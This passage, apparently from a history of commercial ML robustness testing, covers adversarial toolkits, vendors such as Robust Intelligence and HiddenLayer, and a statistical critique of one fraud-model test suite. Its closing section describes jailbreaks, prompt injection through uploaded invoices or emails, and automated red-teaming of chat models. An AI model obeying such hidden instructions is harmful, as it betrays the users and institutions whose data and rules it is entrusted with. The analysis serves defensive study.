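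The critics' point matters most when the correct label is still one of the model's classes, as with a blurred picture of a cat. If the input belongs to a class the model doesn't have, any label it gives is wrong, so a detector that flags the input as unfamiliar also catches an error. A company should decide which of these cases it expects before it buys a detector. An AUROC measured on photographs of scenes is weak evidence of how the detector will handle either case in the company's own data.

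To check a whole stream with only a few labels, Rabanser and colleagues suggest training a classifier to tell old inputs from new ones, then having a person label the inputs it most confidently classifies as new. If the original model gets most of these right, the shift is probably harmless. If it gets many wrong, the bank has reason to worry, although the error rate on the most unusual transactions will usually overstate the error rate on all transactions.

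## The first companies and open toolkits, 2018 to 2022

By 2018, published papers described most of the attacks and drift tests a bank would need to test its fraud model, but the bank's staff would have had to turn them into working software. Some researchers wrote this software and released it as free, open toolkits. DARPA, the US defence research agency, funded more of this work, and several professors founded companies to sell tests.

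### Toolkits anyone could run

A researcher who writes an attack from scratch can easily make a mistake, and a faulty attack makes the defence look stronger than it is. CleverHans, a Python library, provided reference versions of the standard attacks. *Technical Report on the CleverHans v2.1.0 Adversarial Examples Library* (Papernot, Faghri and colleagues, 2016) has 26 authors, from universities, Google Brain, the security company Symantec and elsewhere. The library is named after a horse that seemed to do arithmetic but was reading its questioner's body language. It was not the first such toolkit, since *A Survey on Resilient Machine Learning* (2017) also lists two from the University of Cagliari, where Battista Biggio worked on the PDF attacks.

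In a slide reproduced in *Defense Against the Dark Arts* (2018), Ian Goodfellow wrote that developers who benchmarked with CleverHans could be sure their models were robust to the best known attacks. This was too optimistic, because a general library can't contain adaptive attacks like those Athalye and colleagues published that year.

*Measuring the Transferability of Adversarial Examples* (2019) describes Foolbox, another Python library, which offers attacks that use gradients, noise or different norms. Foolbox automates the search for the smallest change that fools a model, so a tester does not have to try one size limit after another.

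IBM's Adversarial Robustness Toolbox (ART) includes attacks, methods for making models more robust, certification, and detectors that flag suspicious inputs while a model is running, according to *Adversarial Robustness Toolbox v1.0.0* (2018). It also works with decision trees, random forests and logistic regression, which banks use more than image networks. The tester wraps the model in a standard interface, chooses an attack and a limit on how much it can change the inputs, and then measures the model's accuracy on the altered inputs. The bank still has to write its own threat model.

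Microsoft released Counterfit in 2021 for security staff who were not machine learning specialists. It let them run attacks from ART and from TextAttack, a similar toolkit for language-processing models, through a single command-line interface.

Two other toolkits tested for everyday failures. Marco Tulio Ribeiro and colleagues published CheckList in 2020 to test language-processing models for specific behaviours. A tester writes a sentence template, and the software fills in the blanks to make hundreds of test cases. Some check a basic skill, such as understanding "not". Others check that an irrelevant edit, such as changing a person's name, does not change the answer. A third kind checks that the answer does not move in the wrong direction. For example, adding a complaint to a review should not make its score more positive. In a small user study, practitioners with CheckList found almost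 three times as many bugs as those without it.

Alibi Detect, from the London software company Seldon, includes detectors for unusual inputs, adversarial inputs and drift. Its drift tests include the method that did best in the comparison by Rabanser and colleagues, so a company could now run that method with a few lines of code.

### DARPA's programme

DARPA announced the Guaranteeing AI Robustness against Deception (GARD) programme in 2019. It funded theory and new defences, but its most visible results were the evaluation tools it released in late 2021. One was Armory, a testbed that runs attacks and defences in fixed scenarios so that others can repeat the tests. GARD also supported further work on IBM's toolbox. MITRE, a non-profit research organisation, contributed APRICOT, a set of over 1,000 photographs of printed adversarial patches in public places. Google researchers contributed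 teaching material.

These tools addressed two problems in earlier research: evaluations that nobody could reproduce and attacks that existed only in digital files. They did not provide the guarantee in the programme's name, because an adaptive attack might still break a defence that had passed every Armory test.

### Robust Intelligence

Yaron Singer joined a small machine learning research team at Google in 2011 and the Harvard faculty in 2013. He was mainly interested in what happens when an algorithm treats a model's predictions as facts. Warner's *A Robust Safeguard for Generative AI*, a company history published by the company's investor Sequoia, gives Singer's example of a navigation app that predicts the travel time on each street and then looks for the fastest route.

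Suppose ten routes all actually take 30 minutes, and the predictions have independent, normally distributed errors with a standard deviation of 3 minutes. The predictions are right on average, but the app picks the lowest of the ten, which averages about 25.4 minutes. Choosing the best prediction tends to select the one with the most favourable error.

Balkanski, Rubinstein and Singer (2015), in *The Limitations of Optimization from Samples*, proved that the problem can be much worse than this. One case is coverage, such as choosing a fixed number of shop sites to reach as many people as possible. An algorithm can learn from examples to predict how many people a set of sites will reach, and it could find a good set if it knew exactly how many people every set would reach. But with any reasonable number of examples, no algorithm can guarantee even a fixed fraction of the best possible coverage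 in every case.

A later paper was closer to robustness testing. Chen, Lucier and colleagues (2017), in *Robust Optimization for Non-Convex Objectives*, trained networks to read handwritten digits under several kinds of image corruption. They wanted the lowest possible loss on whichever corruption was worst. Their algorithm trains a network on a weighted mixture of corruptions, then raises the weight of those that the networks so far have handled badly, and repeats. At the end it combines all the networks. If losses lie between 0 and 1, the worst-case loss after $T$ rounds is at most

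$$\alpha\tau+\sqrt{\frac{2\log m}{T}}$$

where $m$ is the number of corruptions and $\tau$ is the best achievable worst-case loss. The factor $\alpha$ says how close each round of training comes to the best result for its mixture. With four corruptions, the second term is about 0.24 after 50 rounds and 0.05 after 1,000. Nobody can guarantee a value of $\alpha$ for neural networks, but in the experiments the method clearly beat training for average performance.

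Singer also worked on deliberate attacks. In Harvard Magazine's *AI and adversarial attacks* (2019), he suggested keeping several classifiers so that an attacker could not know which one was in use. This defence is limited because an attacker can look for an input that fools most of the classifiers.

He founded Robust Intelligence in 2019 with Kojin Oshiba, a former student. Late that year, they showed JPMorgan Chase weaknesses in its models, but the bank turned them down because one of its engineers saw no current need for such a product. According to Shulman's *The Israeli Harvard professor who raised $30 million from Tiger Global* (2021), the company raised $3 million in seed funding and another $11 million in March 2020. It announced the combined $14 million that October.

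It is unclear how many customers the company had by then. Global Venturing reported ten clients and 15 staff at the time of the announcement. According to Warner, the company made its first sale in September 2020, to the travel company Expedia, when the product was still a mock-up made with design software. Some months later, seven of the twelve employees left, discouraged that the company had won only one customer in a year and a half. The ten clients may have included trials, but either way the figure is weak evidence of demand from paying customers.

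The company's researchers also published an attack on software that banks already used to read photographed cheques. *Adversarial Attacks on Binary Image Recognition Systems* (Balkanski, Chase and colleagues, 2020) describes the attack. The software works with images in which each pixel is either black or white, so an attacker can't hide a change by making pixels slightly darker. The attack algorithm repeatedly flips whichever pixel most reduces the model's confidence in the right answer. It only flips pixels on the edges of letters and digits, where people are less likely to notice.

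A cheque states the amount in both digits and words, and a separate model reads each. The system flags the cheque if the two readings differ, so an attack has to make both models read the same wrong amount. Balkanski and colleagues did this against software they had licensed from suppliers to most of the major US banks. Their threat model favours the attacker, who can query the models repeatedly and see their confidence scores. Someone depositing a cheque through a phone app might see only whether the bank accepted it.

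In December 2021, the company raised another $30 million in a round led by the investment firm Tiger Global. It had about 50 employees by then, and SiliconANGLE's *Tiger Global leads $30M round for AI reliability startup Robust Intelligence* (2021) named PayPal and Bosch as users. Calcalist's *The man who's restoring common logic to artificial intelligence* put sales at tens of millions of dollars, but the article is a profile based on an interview with Singer and provides no financial accounts to support the figure.

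The product combined a stress tester, which ran hundreds of checks on a model before release, with an AI firewall, which monitored the model's inputs and outputs afterwards. The firewall used what the tests had found about that model's weaknesses, according to Globes' *Robust Intelligence to expand Israel activities after raising $30m*. SiliconANGLE described a firewall that notified developers of problems, while Globes and Shulman wrote that it could also correct data before the model received it. The difference matters to a bank because a firewall that changes a payment record before the model scores it is part of the decision and needs validation too.

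These descriptions show little of Singer's theory. One fraud model produced different outputs depending on whether a country code was in capitals, and finding that fault takes a systematic search but no new theorem. His research probably did more to help the company choose its problem and gain credibility with investors than to shape the individual checks.

### Explanations for banks

TruEra also came out of university research, in its case on explaining models. Anupam Datta, a professor at Carnegie Mellon, and his doctoral student Shayak Sen began this research in 2014, after Datta's team found gender bias in online advertising but could not tell exactly what caused it. They founded the company with Will Uppington in 2019, according to its page *TruEra*. It had raised more than $17 million by the end of 2020, according to SiliconANGLE's *AI explainability specialist Truera closes $12M round*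 (2020).

Their method, Quantitative Input Influence, changes a model's inputs and measures how its output responds. It credits each input with its average effect over all combinations of the other inputs, a quantity called the Shapley value. Suppose a model predicts a 2% risk of default for an ordinary mortgage. A large loan relative to the house price raises the risk to 5%, a high interest rate raises it to 3%, and both together raise it to 10%. The large loan adds 3 points on its own and 7 when the rate is already high, so its share of the 8-point increase is the average, 5 points. The interest rate gets the remaining 3.

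In *Machine learning explainability in finance*, a 2019 Bank of England working paper, Bracke, Datta and colleagues tried the method on a model that predicted mortgage defaults. The current interest rate and the size of the loan relative to the house price were among the main drivers, as economists would expect, but explanations varied a lot between groups of loans. They warned that notable uncertainties about the model remained.

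Explanations can help with robustness by revealing when a model relies on a spurious feature, such as the unusual device in the simplified fraud model earlier. They can also mislead. Cickovic and Serafino (2026) warn in *Explainability in machine learning* that popular explanation methods depend on strict assumptions about the data that rarely hold. For instance, changing one input at a time can create a loan that no bank would make, and the model's output for that loan is a poor guide to its output for real ones.

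### From certificates to diagnosis

LatticeFlow has the most direct link to the research on certified robustness. Petar Tsankov and Martin Vechev, who had worked on the AI² analyser, founded it in 2020 with Pavol Bielik and Andreas Krause, also from ETH Zurich. After AI², Vechev's group had developed ERAN, a verification system that got the highest score in a 2020 competition for certifying neural networks, according to Startupticker.ch's *LatticeFlow raises $2.8M to enable reliable and trustworthy AI*. The group had also worked on certifying robustness to changes such as rotation, as ETH SRI Lab's *Safe Artificial Intelligence* shows.

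The company offered something broader than certificates. A certificate that small changes to a photograph won't alter a model's answer is of limited use to a customer whose training photographs are mislabeled. When the company raised $2.8 million in January 2021, ETH Zurich (2021) described a product that would assess a model and suggest improvements, for example to a driver assistance system that misreads a stop sign in bright sunlight. By the time it raised $12 million in 2022, its platform was for diagnosing and fixing faults in both data and models, according to INSAIT's *LatticeFlow*.

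### An attack on antivirus software

HiddenLayer's founders, Chris Sestito, Tanner Burns and James Ballard, had worked at Cylance, a company that used a neural network to recognise malware. In July 2019, researchers at the security company Skylight Cyber found that they could get malware past the network by appending text from a harmless program. The text came from the video game Rocket League, according to Dark Reading's *Startup Aims to Secure AI, Machine Learning Development* (2022). Spammers had used the same trick, adding innocent words to their messages.

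Accounts differ on how serious this was. HiddenLayer's website describes attackers who could produce files that would evade detection and infect every Cylance customer. Cylance's owner, BlackBerry (2019), said the technique was not universal and bypassed only one of the product's anti-malware components, in certain circumstances. CERT Coordination Center's *Cylance Antivirus Products Susceptible to Concatenation Bypass* (2019), an independent vulnerability note, is the most useful account. It gives a success rate of about 85% in the researchers' tests and 50% in Cylance's own, and concludes that an attacker would need little effort at either rate. None of the three accounts reports an actual infection.

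Cylance removed the features that were easiest to manipulate and added checks for tampering. CERT expected this to stop the published trick but thought the remaining features could almost certainly be manipulated in other ways. Three years after the CleverHans report, CERT was advising developers of security products to keep their traditional detection methods and to test their models with CleverHans, Foolbox or IBM's toolbox.

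HiddenLayer started in March 2022 with $6 million in seed funding. It launched a product that monitors the traffic to and from a model for signs of an attack, without needing access to the model or the raw data (HiddenLayer, 2022). This approach makes sense against an attacker who sends thousands of trial inputs, as Lowd and Meek's spammer did. It would be less useful against someone who develops an attack on a substitute model and sends only the finished input.

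Mindgard, founded the same year, came out of Lancaster University. The university names its researchers Peter Garraghan and Neeraj Suri as founders, along with Steve Street, and describes the product as automated threat analysis, detection and response based on years of its AI security research. Mindgard also had public support, including grants from UK research bodies and a place in a government-funded programme for academic start-ups. Private investors put in £3 million in 2023.

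### What the first buyers wanted

Robust Intelligence's sales pitch changed between its first two funding announcements. In October 2020, Global Venturing described tools to prevent malicious attacks, and Singer spoke of securing artificial intelligence. By December 2021, the company was promising to protect models from making mistakes, and its main example was the fraud model with the capital letters. That model's data had come from several sources with slightly different formats, and the company stressed that nobody had corrupted it on purpose.

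Singer also described an insurance model that might receive a birth year instead of an age and treat a customer as 1,985 years old, and an airfare that might arrive in yen instead of dollars. A simple range check would catch either mistake, but someone has to write one for every field of every model, and data science teams often have other priorities.

He also told Calcalist that the firewall could have given early warning of the losses at Zillow, a US property company that had just closed its home-buying business after its model mispriced houses. This claim is harder to accept. A drift test might well have detected that houses were taking longer to sell, but it would not have shown whether the predicted prices were wrong, or by how much.

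Expedia's purchase is the best-documented case of a customer buying for quality rather than security. According to Warner, Expedia's vice-president of data science employed many people with doctorates who were good researchers but weaker programmers, and he wanted help finding faults in their models. This is an investor's account, and it doesn't include error counts from before and after the purchase. The public record on PayPal, Bosch and the insurer Tokio Marine is little more than their names in articles about the company's funding.

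TruEra's customers had a different reason to buy. VentureBeat's *Truera applies explainability AI research to grow its model evaluation platform* reported that the company's first users were checking regulatory compliance in banking and insurance. In its launch post, TruEra wrote that the model risk team at Standard Chartered, an international bank, had used the software to examine new credit models before supporting their release. Two of the bank's executives gave statements for the launch, one of them in insideHPC's *Truera Launches Model Intelligence Platform to Solve Machine Learning’s Black Box Problem* (2020). They spoke of fair and transparent models and of getting more of them into production faster, but neither mentioned attackers. Both were describing what they expected from the product, so their statements are better evidence of why the bank bought it than of how well it worked.

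Evidence for this demand also comes from outside the vendors. FinRegLab (2021), a research organisation, began studying such tools with Stanford researchers because questions about explainability and fairness had made lenders hesitant to use machine learning for credit decisions. A lender can't use its new model until its risk department approves it, which is a strong reason to pay for software that helps with the approval.

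LatticeFlow's named users included the Swiss Federal Railways, the US Army and Germany's federal information security office. In the ETH announcement, only the railways' staff explained their interest, which was in reliable automated monitoring of rail infrastructure. The army and the security office may have cared more about attacks, but the announcement doesn't describe their work.

There is less evidence of demand for protection against attackers. HiddenLayer named no customer at its launch, and Mindgard's university page mentions only unnamed intelligence organisations. Such customers have good reasons for secrecy, so the demand may still have existed. By October 2022, HiddenLayer was also selling security audit reports, according to SiliconANGLE's *New HiddenLayer platform provides protection for machine learning models* (2022). A security team could show these to its managers or auditors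 even if nobody had attacked the model.

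## From research paper to product test: one commercial test suite in detail

Robust Intelligence's published documentation for its tests includes the calculations behind them and sample results for a fraud-detection model, so an outsider can recompute some of the results and check what passing a test meant. The sample data has 10,000 card transactions, 370 of them fraudulent.

### Three stages

Robust Intelligence's *RIME and machine learning* describes the Robust Intelligence Model Engine (RIME), a platform that works at three stages. Before release, stress tests check for particular kinds of failure. Once the model is in use, an AI firewall checks each input before the model receives it, and can flag it, block it or fill in a replacement value. Continuous tests repeat many of the stress tests at regular intervals, using recent data instead of the original test data.

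The customer supplies a reference set of clean training data and an evaluation set of held-out data of the kind the model will receive in production. The customer can also supply labels, the model's predictions, or access to the model itself. Robust Intelligence describes this access as a function that takes an input and returns a prediction, so the software works with any type of model but cannot look inside it. Without a model or predictions, the software still checks data quality and drift.

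Each test returns a pass or a warning graded Low, Medium or High. In many tests the grade depends on how common a problem is and how much it affects the model. For example, one test looks for categories missing from the reference data. In Robust Intelligence's *AI Stress Tests*, the version 0.16 walkthrough, this test found nine transactions with an unfamiliar operating system. Some had version numbers with dots, such as "10.9", and others had underscores, such as "10_12_2", so the data may have come from sources with different formats. The software also put unfamiliar values into ordinary transactions, and the model's accuracy stayed at 97.0%. The test gave a Low warning, which seems about right.

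Another test infers a normal range for each numeric field. For the payment amount, the range was −30.13 to 4,396.23, and two transactions fell outside it. A payment of −20 would have passed, although a person who knew the data would probably question it unless the bank recorded refunds that way. The software infers these limits from the data alone, so somebody still has to check them.

Because RIME sets up the firewall from the stress test results, a failure that the tests miss may also get past the firewall. According to Robust Intelligence's *Release Notes*, the company deprecated the original firewall interface in version 2.2 and replaced it in version 2.3 with one named after continuous tests, to make its purpose clearer. Version 2.2 also stopped counting model performance results in the severity grades of continuous tests and moved scheduled performance tests to a separate section. A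 user who looked only at the severity grade could miss a fall in accuracy.

### The papers behind the tests

Robust Intelligence's *RIME model testing* lists academic literature beside most categories of test, along with regulations the tests are supposed to help satisfy. For attacks, the company cites the paper by Goodfellow and colleagues that introduced the fast gradient sign method, and a 2020 paper by Kotyan and Vargas on why testers need both $\ell_0$ and $\ell_\infty$ attacks. For drift, it cites two 2021 papers by Ackerman and colleagues. For differences between groups, it cites FreaAI, a method that automatically extracts slices of data to test. The list includes no work by Yaron Singer or his co-founder.

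A test is often only loosely connected to a paper. The fast gradient sign method needs the model's gradient, but RIME receives only predictions. The company's retraining example uses CatBoost, which builds models from decision trees. Such a model's score changes in steps, so its gradient is zero almost everywhere and the method would not work even with full access to the model.

The product still limits the attacker's changes. In RIME's settings, the $\ell_0$ limit caps the number of fields a test may change, and the $\ell_\infty$ limit caps the change to any one field as a share of its range. If ages run from 0 to 120, a limit of 10% lets the test change an age by at most 12 years. RIME also offers HopSkipJump, a published attack that needs only the model's final answers, so it suits this kind of access.

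### Estimating accuracy without labels

Average Thresholded Confidence, or ATC, went from paper to product almost unchanged. It estimates a model's accuracy on new, unlabeled data, which is useful to a bank that may wait weeks to learn which payments were fraudulent.

The software starts with labelled reference data and the model's confidence $c(x)$ in each answer, which is the highest probability the model gives to any label. It chooses a threshold $t$ so that the share of answers below $t$ equals the model's error rate. The estimated accuracy on new data is the share of answers at or above the same threshold:

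$$\Pr_{\text{ref}}\big[c(x)<t\big]=1-\mathrm{acc}_{\text{ref}},\qquad \widehat{\mathrm{acc}}_{\text{new}}=\Pr_{\text{new}}\big[c(x)\ge t\big]$$

In the example from Robust Intelligence's *Tests*, a model is 85% accurate on the reference data, so 15% of its answers are below the threshold. On the new data, only 55% of answers are above it, so the test estimates the model's accuracy at 55% and gives a warning.

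The method can estimate how many answers are wrong without identifying which ones. Suppose the model makes 150 mistakes on 1,000 reference transactions. The software sets the threshold so that 150 answers fall below it, but perhaps only 90 of these are wrong. The other 60 mistakes are then above the threshold. The method counts 60 right answers as wrong and 60 wrong answers as right, and the two errors cancel. According to *Leveraging Unlabeled Data to Predict Out-of-Distribution Performance* (2022), which introduced ATC, the estimates should be useful only if the threshold also works on the new data.

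The errors may no longer cancel. Suppose 450 of 1,000 new answers are below the threshold, as in the company's example, but answers on each side are as reliable as before. About 40% of the answers below the threshold and 93% of those above it are right, so the true accuracy is about 69%. ATC still gives 55%, so a warning is justified, but the estimated fall in accuracy is nearly twice the actual fall.

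ATC can also miss a fall in accuracy entirely, because confidence depends only on the input and the model. If the bank changes what it counts as fraud, the inputs and the 85% estimate stay the same, however many answers are now wrong. *Counterfactual Model Testing Under Distribution Shift* (2026) notes that methods for estimating performance without labels commonly assume that the relation between inputs and labels has not changed. The company recommends a simpler RIME test, which tracks average confidence, as a proxy for performance when either the inputs or this relation may change, but the test cannot detect a change in the relation alone.

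An attacker can make the estimate misleading. In the sample data, the fraud that the model missed most badly was a payment of 1,795.80 with a fraud score of 0.0033. The model was 99.7% confident that the payment was legitimate, so ATC would almost certainly count this prediction as correct. If thieves made thousands of similar payments, the estimated accuracy would rise while the bank lost more money.

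*Bridging Domain Expertise and Generalization for Performance Estimation* (2026) criticises methods that rely only on evidence from the model under test, because that model's predictions can become biased under shift. The paper adds evidence from a second, more general model. Robust Intelligence's later list of RIME tests, *Model Tests*, still includes ATC. ATC is a reasonable way to detect changes that make the model less confident, but a steady estimate is weak evidence that accuracy has held up.

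### Changing one field

RIME's single-feature test takes a sample of transactions and changes one field in each. It searches for the value that moves the fraud score furthest in the wrong direction, which means up for an honest transaction and down for a fraudulent one. It then averages the score changes over the sample.

In the walkthroughs for versions 0.16 and 0.17, the test changed the field that describes the customer's device. The average score change over ten transactions was 0.00555 on a scale from 0 to 1, and the model passed.

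Ten transactions are too few to support a strong conclusion. If a weakness affects 5% of transactions, the chance that a random sample of ten contains none of them is $0.95^{10}$, or about 60%. A sample needs 59 transactions to have a 95% chance of including at least one affected transaction.

Only 3.7% of the transactions are fraudulent, so a random sample of ten also has a 69% chance of containing no fraud. The test would then measure how easily someone could make honest payments look fraudulent, which would not help a thief. The bank would learn more by running the test on the 370 known frauds.

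Averaging can hide a serious failure even when the sample includes it. Suppose nine scores do not change and the tenth, for a fraudulent payment, falls from 0.95 to 0.50. A bank that blocks payments that score above 0.6 would let this one through. The average change is only 0.045, so the test passes in version 0.17.

It would not have been a pass in version 0.16, because the default thresholds changed between the two:

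| Average score change | Grade in version 0.16 | Grade in version 0.17 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.00555 (the example) | Pass | Pass |
| 0.03 | Low | Pass |
| 0.12 | High | Low |
| 0.30 | High | High |

Robust Intelligence's *AI Stress Tests* for version 0.17 lists thresholds of 0.05, 0.15 and 0.25 for the three grades, up from 0.01, 0.05 and 0.1 in version 0.16. The company may have wanted fewer warnings about harmless changes. But a bank could upgrade the software and see a warning disappear without changing its model, so anyone comparing two reports needs to know which version produced each.

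The search may also be weak. The search count in the example is ten, which presumably limits how many values it tries for each transaction. If a field has hundreds of possible values, a small score change could mean that the model hardly uses the field, or that the search missed the harmful values. Researchers had the same problem with neural networks, where some attacks failed because the attacks themselves were poor.

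The test also does not account for which fields a thief controls. *TabularBench* (2024), a benchmark for attacks on models that use tabular data, notes that a credit applicant can alter only some of a model's features. It also criticises attacks that ignore how features relate to each other. If RIME changes the device to an iPhone but leaves the operating system as Windows, it creates a transaction that no real phone would send. Another RIME test looks for inconsistent values of this kind, so the suite could flag an input that its own attack had created. Robust Intelligence's *Image Classification Tests* gives the example of a US address with a Central European time zone.

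Robust Intelligence gives a different reason for the single-feature test. It presents the attack as a way to find unfamiliar inputs on which the model behaves badly, and calls a change to one field "one proxy" for realistic unfamiliar data. This is a sensible use of an attack algorithm, because one field can easily arrive with a wrong value while the others are correct, and a developer would want to know if that moved the score a lot. But a pass is then better evidence that the model can handle faulty data than that it can resist thieves.

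### The group with the lowest accuracy

The subset test splits the data by the values of one field and compares the model's accuracy in each group with its overall accuracy. In the sample data, accuracy was 92.9% on 947 mobile transactions and 96.9% overall. The standard error for the mobile group is about 0.83 percentage points, so the 4.0-point difference is about 4.8 standard errors and very unlikely to be chance. Version 0.16 gave the difference a Medium warning.

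The output also includes a number named "pos_rate", which is 11.3% for the mobile group. The name could refer to the share of transactions that the model flagged or the share that were fraudulent. Version 0.17 prints the underlying counts, which show that it is the fraudulent share. Of the mobile group's 947 transactions, 107 were fraudulent (11.3%), and the model flagged only 50 (5.3%).

These counts also show how many frauds the model caught. It made 67 mistakes on mobile transactions. If it caught $a$ frauds, it missed $107-a$ and raised $50-a$ false alarms, so $157-2a=67$ and $a=45$. The same calculation works for the other groups:

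| Device type | Transactions | Frauds | Frauds caught | Model's accuracy | Accuracy of always answering "no fraud" |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mobile | 947 | 107 | 45 (42%) | 92.9% | 88.7% |
| Desktop | 1,504 | 100 | 26 (26%) | 94.6% | 93.4% |
| Not recorded | 7,549 | 163 | 3 (2%) | 97.9% | 97.8% |
| All | 10,000 | 370 | 74 (20%) | 96.9% | 96.3% |

Accuracy ranks the groups in the wrong order for a bank that wants to stop fraud. The model is most useful on mobile transactions, where it catches 42% of frauds and is 4.2 points more accurate than a program that never flags anything. On transactions with no recorded device type, it misses 160 of 163 frauds, but its accuracy is high because fraud is rare there. A developer who acted on the warning might spend weeks on mobile payments and neglect the transactions with no device type, where the problem is larger.

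Robust Intelligence warns that accuracy is a "weaker" measure for comparing groups, and the suite can also compare recall, the share of frauds that the model catches. Another function, described in the company's *Analyzing Subset Performance*, looks for the worst group across several measures and identifies it as the transactions with no recorded device type. The suite can therefore find the real problem, but the company's walkthrough demonstrates the test with accuracy.

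The result also depends on thresholds the user can choose. With thresholds of 0.001, 0.02 and 0.1, version 0.17 gives the mobile group a Medium warning, as version 0.16 did. The main walkthrough for version 0.17 sets the thresholds to 0.1, 1.0 and 1.0, and the same model passes on the same data. With these settings, a Medium or High warning is impossible, because a group's accuracy cannot be more than 100 percentage points below overall accuracy.

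A program that always answered "no fraud" would also pass. Its accuracy would be 96.3% overall and 88.7% on mobile transactions, and the 7.6-point difference is below the lowest threshold. With the stricter thresholds, it would get a Medium warning, the same grade as the real model. The grade measures how much accuracy varies between groups, so users also need a test of whether the model is any good.

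Strict thresholds can cause false alarms in small groups. In a group of 20, the minimum size in the example, the model has a 47% chance of making at least one mistake even if it is as accurate there as it is overall. A single mistake brings accuracy down to 95%, well past the lowest threshold of 0.001. The sample data has 30 fields, each of which RIME can split into several groups, so some groups will look bad by chance. Version 0.17 prints a margin of error for each group, which helps a careful reader ignore these false alarms.

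The company's example of how to fix a weak group has a more basic problem. The model was 91.4% accurate on one type of product, so the developer doubled the weight of those transactions and retrained the model. The walkthrough reports that accuracy rose to about 96%, but the code measures the first figure on test data and the second on the retraining data. Models are usually more accurate on data they have learned from, so the example does not show that the retraining helped.

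### Drift tests

Most of RIME's drift tests use the population stability index, or PSI, which credit-scoring departments have long used. The software divides the data into categories or ranges. If $p_i$ is the share of old data in category $i$ and $q_i$ is the share of new data, then

$$\mathrm{PSI}=\sum_i (q_i-p_i)\ln\frac{q_i}{p_i}$$

If phones rise from 10% to 40% of transactions, the PSI is 0.3 × ln 4 + 0.3 × ln 1.5 ≈ 0.54. In one of the company's examples, the thresholds for Low, Medium and High warnings are 0.1, 0.2 and 0.3, so this change would trigger a High warning. Starting from 10%, phones would have to reach about 21% of transactions for a Low warning, 27% for Medium and 31% for High.

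The population stability index (PSI) measures how large a difference is, although Robust Intelligence describes it as a measure of statistical significance. This is an advantage for a busy bank. If the share of phones rises from 10% to 10.8%, a significance test on large samples will flag the change, but the PSI is only about 0.0007, too low to trigger the drift test.

Small samples have the opposite problem. With 100 payments in each sample and ten ranges, random variation alone produces an average PSI of about 0.18, which is above the lowest threshold. RIME runs the test only on fields with enough data, so the bank should check what the minimum is.

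The PSI is also insensitive to rare events. If fraud rises from 1 transaction in 1,000 to 1 in 200, the index is only about 0.006. At a threshold of 0.1, the label drift test would not give a warning until fraud reached about 3% of transactions, thirty times the original rate. A fivefold rise in fraud would be an emergency at most banks, so they need a separate alarm for it.

PSI can be large even when the model is as accurate as before. In the earlier importance-weighting example, the same rise in phone transactions increased the error rate only because the model was worse on them. If it had been equally accurate on all transactions, the error rate would not have changed, but the PSI would still be 0.54. RIME therefore combines the amount of drift in a field with the drift's estimated effect on the model. This is better than raising an alarm whenever the data changes, as shift detectors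 were often criticized for doing. But without recent labels the effect is an estimate, with the same difficulties as ATC.

RIME can detect some kinds of concept shift directly if the bank has labels for the new data. One test compares the correlation between a field and the label in the old and new data. If large payments used to be a sign of fraud and no longer are, this correlation will fall even if the distribution of payment amounts stays the same.

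### What the product kept and lost

Academic researchers who developed attacks usually began with a threat model. RIME kept the limits on how many fields could change and by how much, but its defaults leave out what the attacker wants, which fields the attacker controls and how hard each change is to make. No vendor could fill these in for every customer. A thief can easily change a payment's amount but not an account's age, for example, and only the bank knows how its own fields work.

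RIME's tests do not provide the research's formal guarantees either. Randomized smoothing needs only the model's predictions, so RIME's limited access would not have ruled it out. But the method adds random noise to numbers, and it is hard to see what a small amount of noise would mean for a card company or an email domain. Cohen and colleagues also used 100,000 noisy copies to certify a single photograph. RIME's single-feature example uses ten transactions, which makes the test fast enough to repeat for every field but too small to find uncommon weaknesses.

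Coverage can shrink further on large datasets. Robust Intelligence's *Feature Sampling* describes an option that runs the tests only on the features that matter most to the model. This is a sensible way to save time when looking for faults that affect predictions. But the bank might need the other fields for its next model, and it could miss early signs of a broken data feed in them.

The company argues that simple checks are useful because developers judge a model mainly by its performance on a clean, held-out test set, and after release they no longer fully control how data reaches it. Missing values, new categories and changes in capitalisation are ordinary faults that a team can find without a mathematical proof. Ready-made tests also work with any type of model, run on a schedule and need little specialist knowledge. Even a basic test for missing values would help a team that previously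 checked only overall accuracy.

This argument is convincing for data faults, because a fixed list of checks can cover many common cases. It is weaker for attacks, because a thief can look for whatever the list leaves out. Customers can change many of the settings, so a bank could test the frauds it knows about, restrict the attacks to fields a thief controls and compare groups by recall. But making these changes takes much of the expertise that ready-made tests were meant to replace.

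## Language models change the tests and the market, 2023 to 2026

The tests in Robust Intelligence's original product were designed for models that return a label or a score. After OpenAI released ChatGPT in late 2022, many companies began building products on large language models, which take text as input and return text. Suppose the bank now runs an assistant that answers customers' questions, reads documents they upload and can start a refund. The bank still wants to know how the assistant behaves when given unusual or hostile inputs, but most of its old tests can't measure this.

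### Why the older tests did not carry over

An image researcher can limit an attacker to eight brightness steps per pixel because brightness is a number. Text has no comparable natural limit. Deleting "not" from "do not refund this payment" reverses its meaning, while a paraphrase can replace every word without changing what a sentence means. Testers could count changed words, as the spam researchers did, but someone talking to an assistant has no original message to stay close to and can write anything. Gilmer and colleagues had complained in 2018 that limiting attackers to small image changes rarely matched what real attackers could do, and the mismatch is much more obvious with language models.

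The answers are open-ended as well. The bank eventually learns whether a payment was fraudulent, so it can count the fraud model's mistakes. But a customer's question might have thousands of acceptable replies, and no answer key can list them all.

Someone therefore has to judge whether a reply is harmful, and the answer depends on the setting. An explanation of how card thieves work could help a customer avoid fraud or help a beginner commit it. Advice to buy a particular fund is normal from a broker, but not from an assistant that a bank has instructed not to recommend investments. In Calcalist's *Inside Yaron Singer’s surprising $400M sale to Cisco* (2024), Singer warned that attackers could make a bank's AI system recommend specific investments without the bank's knowledge. Testers need to know the bank's rules to check for this.

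### Jailbreaks and prompt injection

A jailbreak is a user's input that gets a language model to break its developer's rules, such as when a customer talks a bank's assistant into explaining how to pass an identity check with false papers. Prompt injection means hiding instructions in material that the model reads, in order to redirect it. For example, a fraudster might hide an instruction in an invoice that an honest customer then uploads, and the customer may be the victim.

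Jailbreaks and prompt injection need different threat models. A jailbreaker sees each reply and can try again, while someone who plants text on a web page may have to wait for a model to find it and may never see the result. Prompt injection became more serious as companies moved from chatbots to agents, systems that use a language model to take actions with tools. OpenAI's *GPT‑Red* (2026) gives the example of an instruction in an email or code repository that tricks a model into sending private data to an outside server.

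### How a test run works

A test run starts with a list of goals. For the bank's assistant, one goal might be to make it reveal another customer's balance. People or a language model can write the list. OpenAI's *Advancing red teaming with people and AI* describes how researchers used GPT-4T to generate forbidden requests, such as asking how to steal a car, and trained a second model to get ChatGPT to answer them. The researchers also looked for ways to keep the attacks varied, because a thousand versions of one successful trick would reveal only one weakness.

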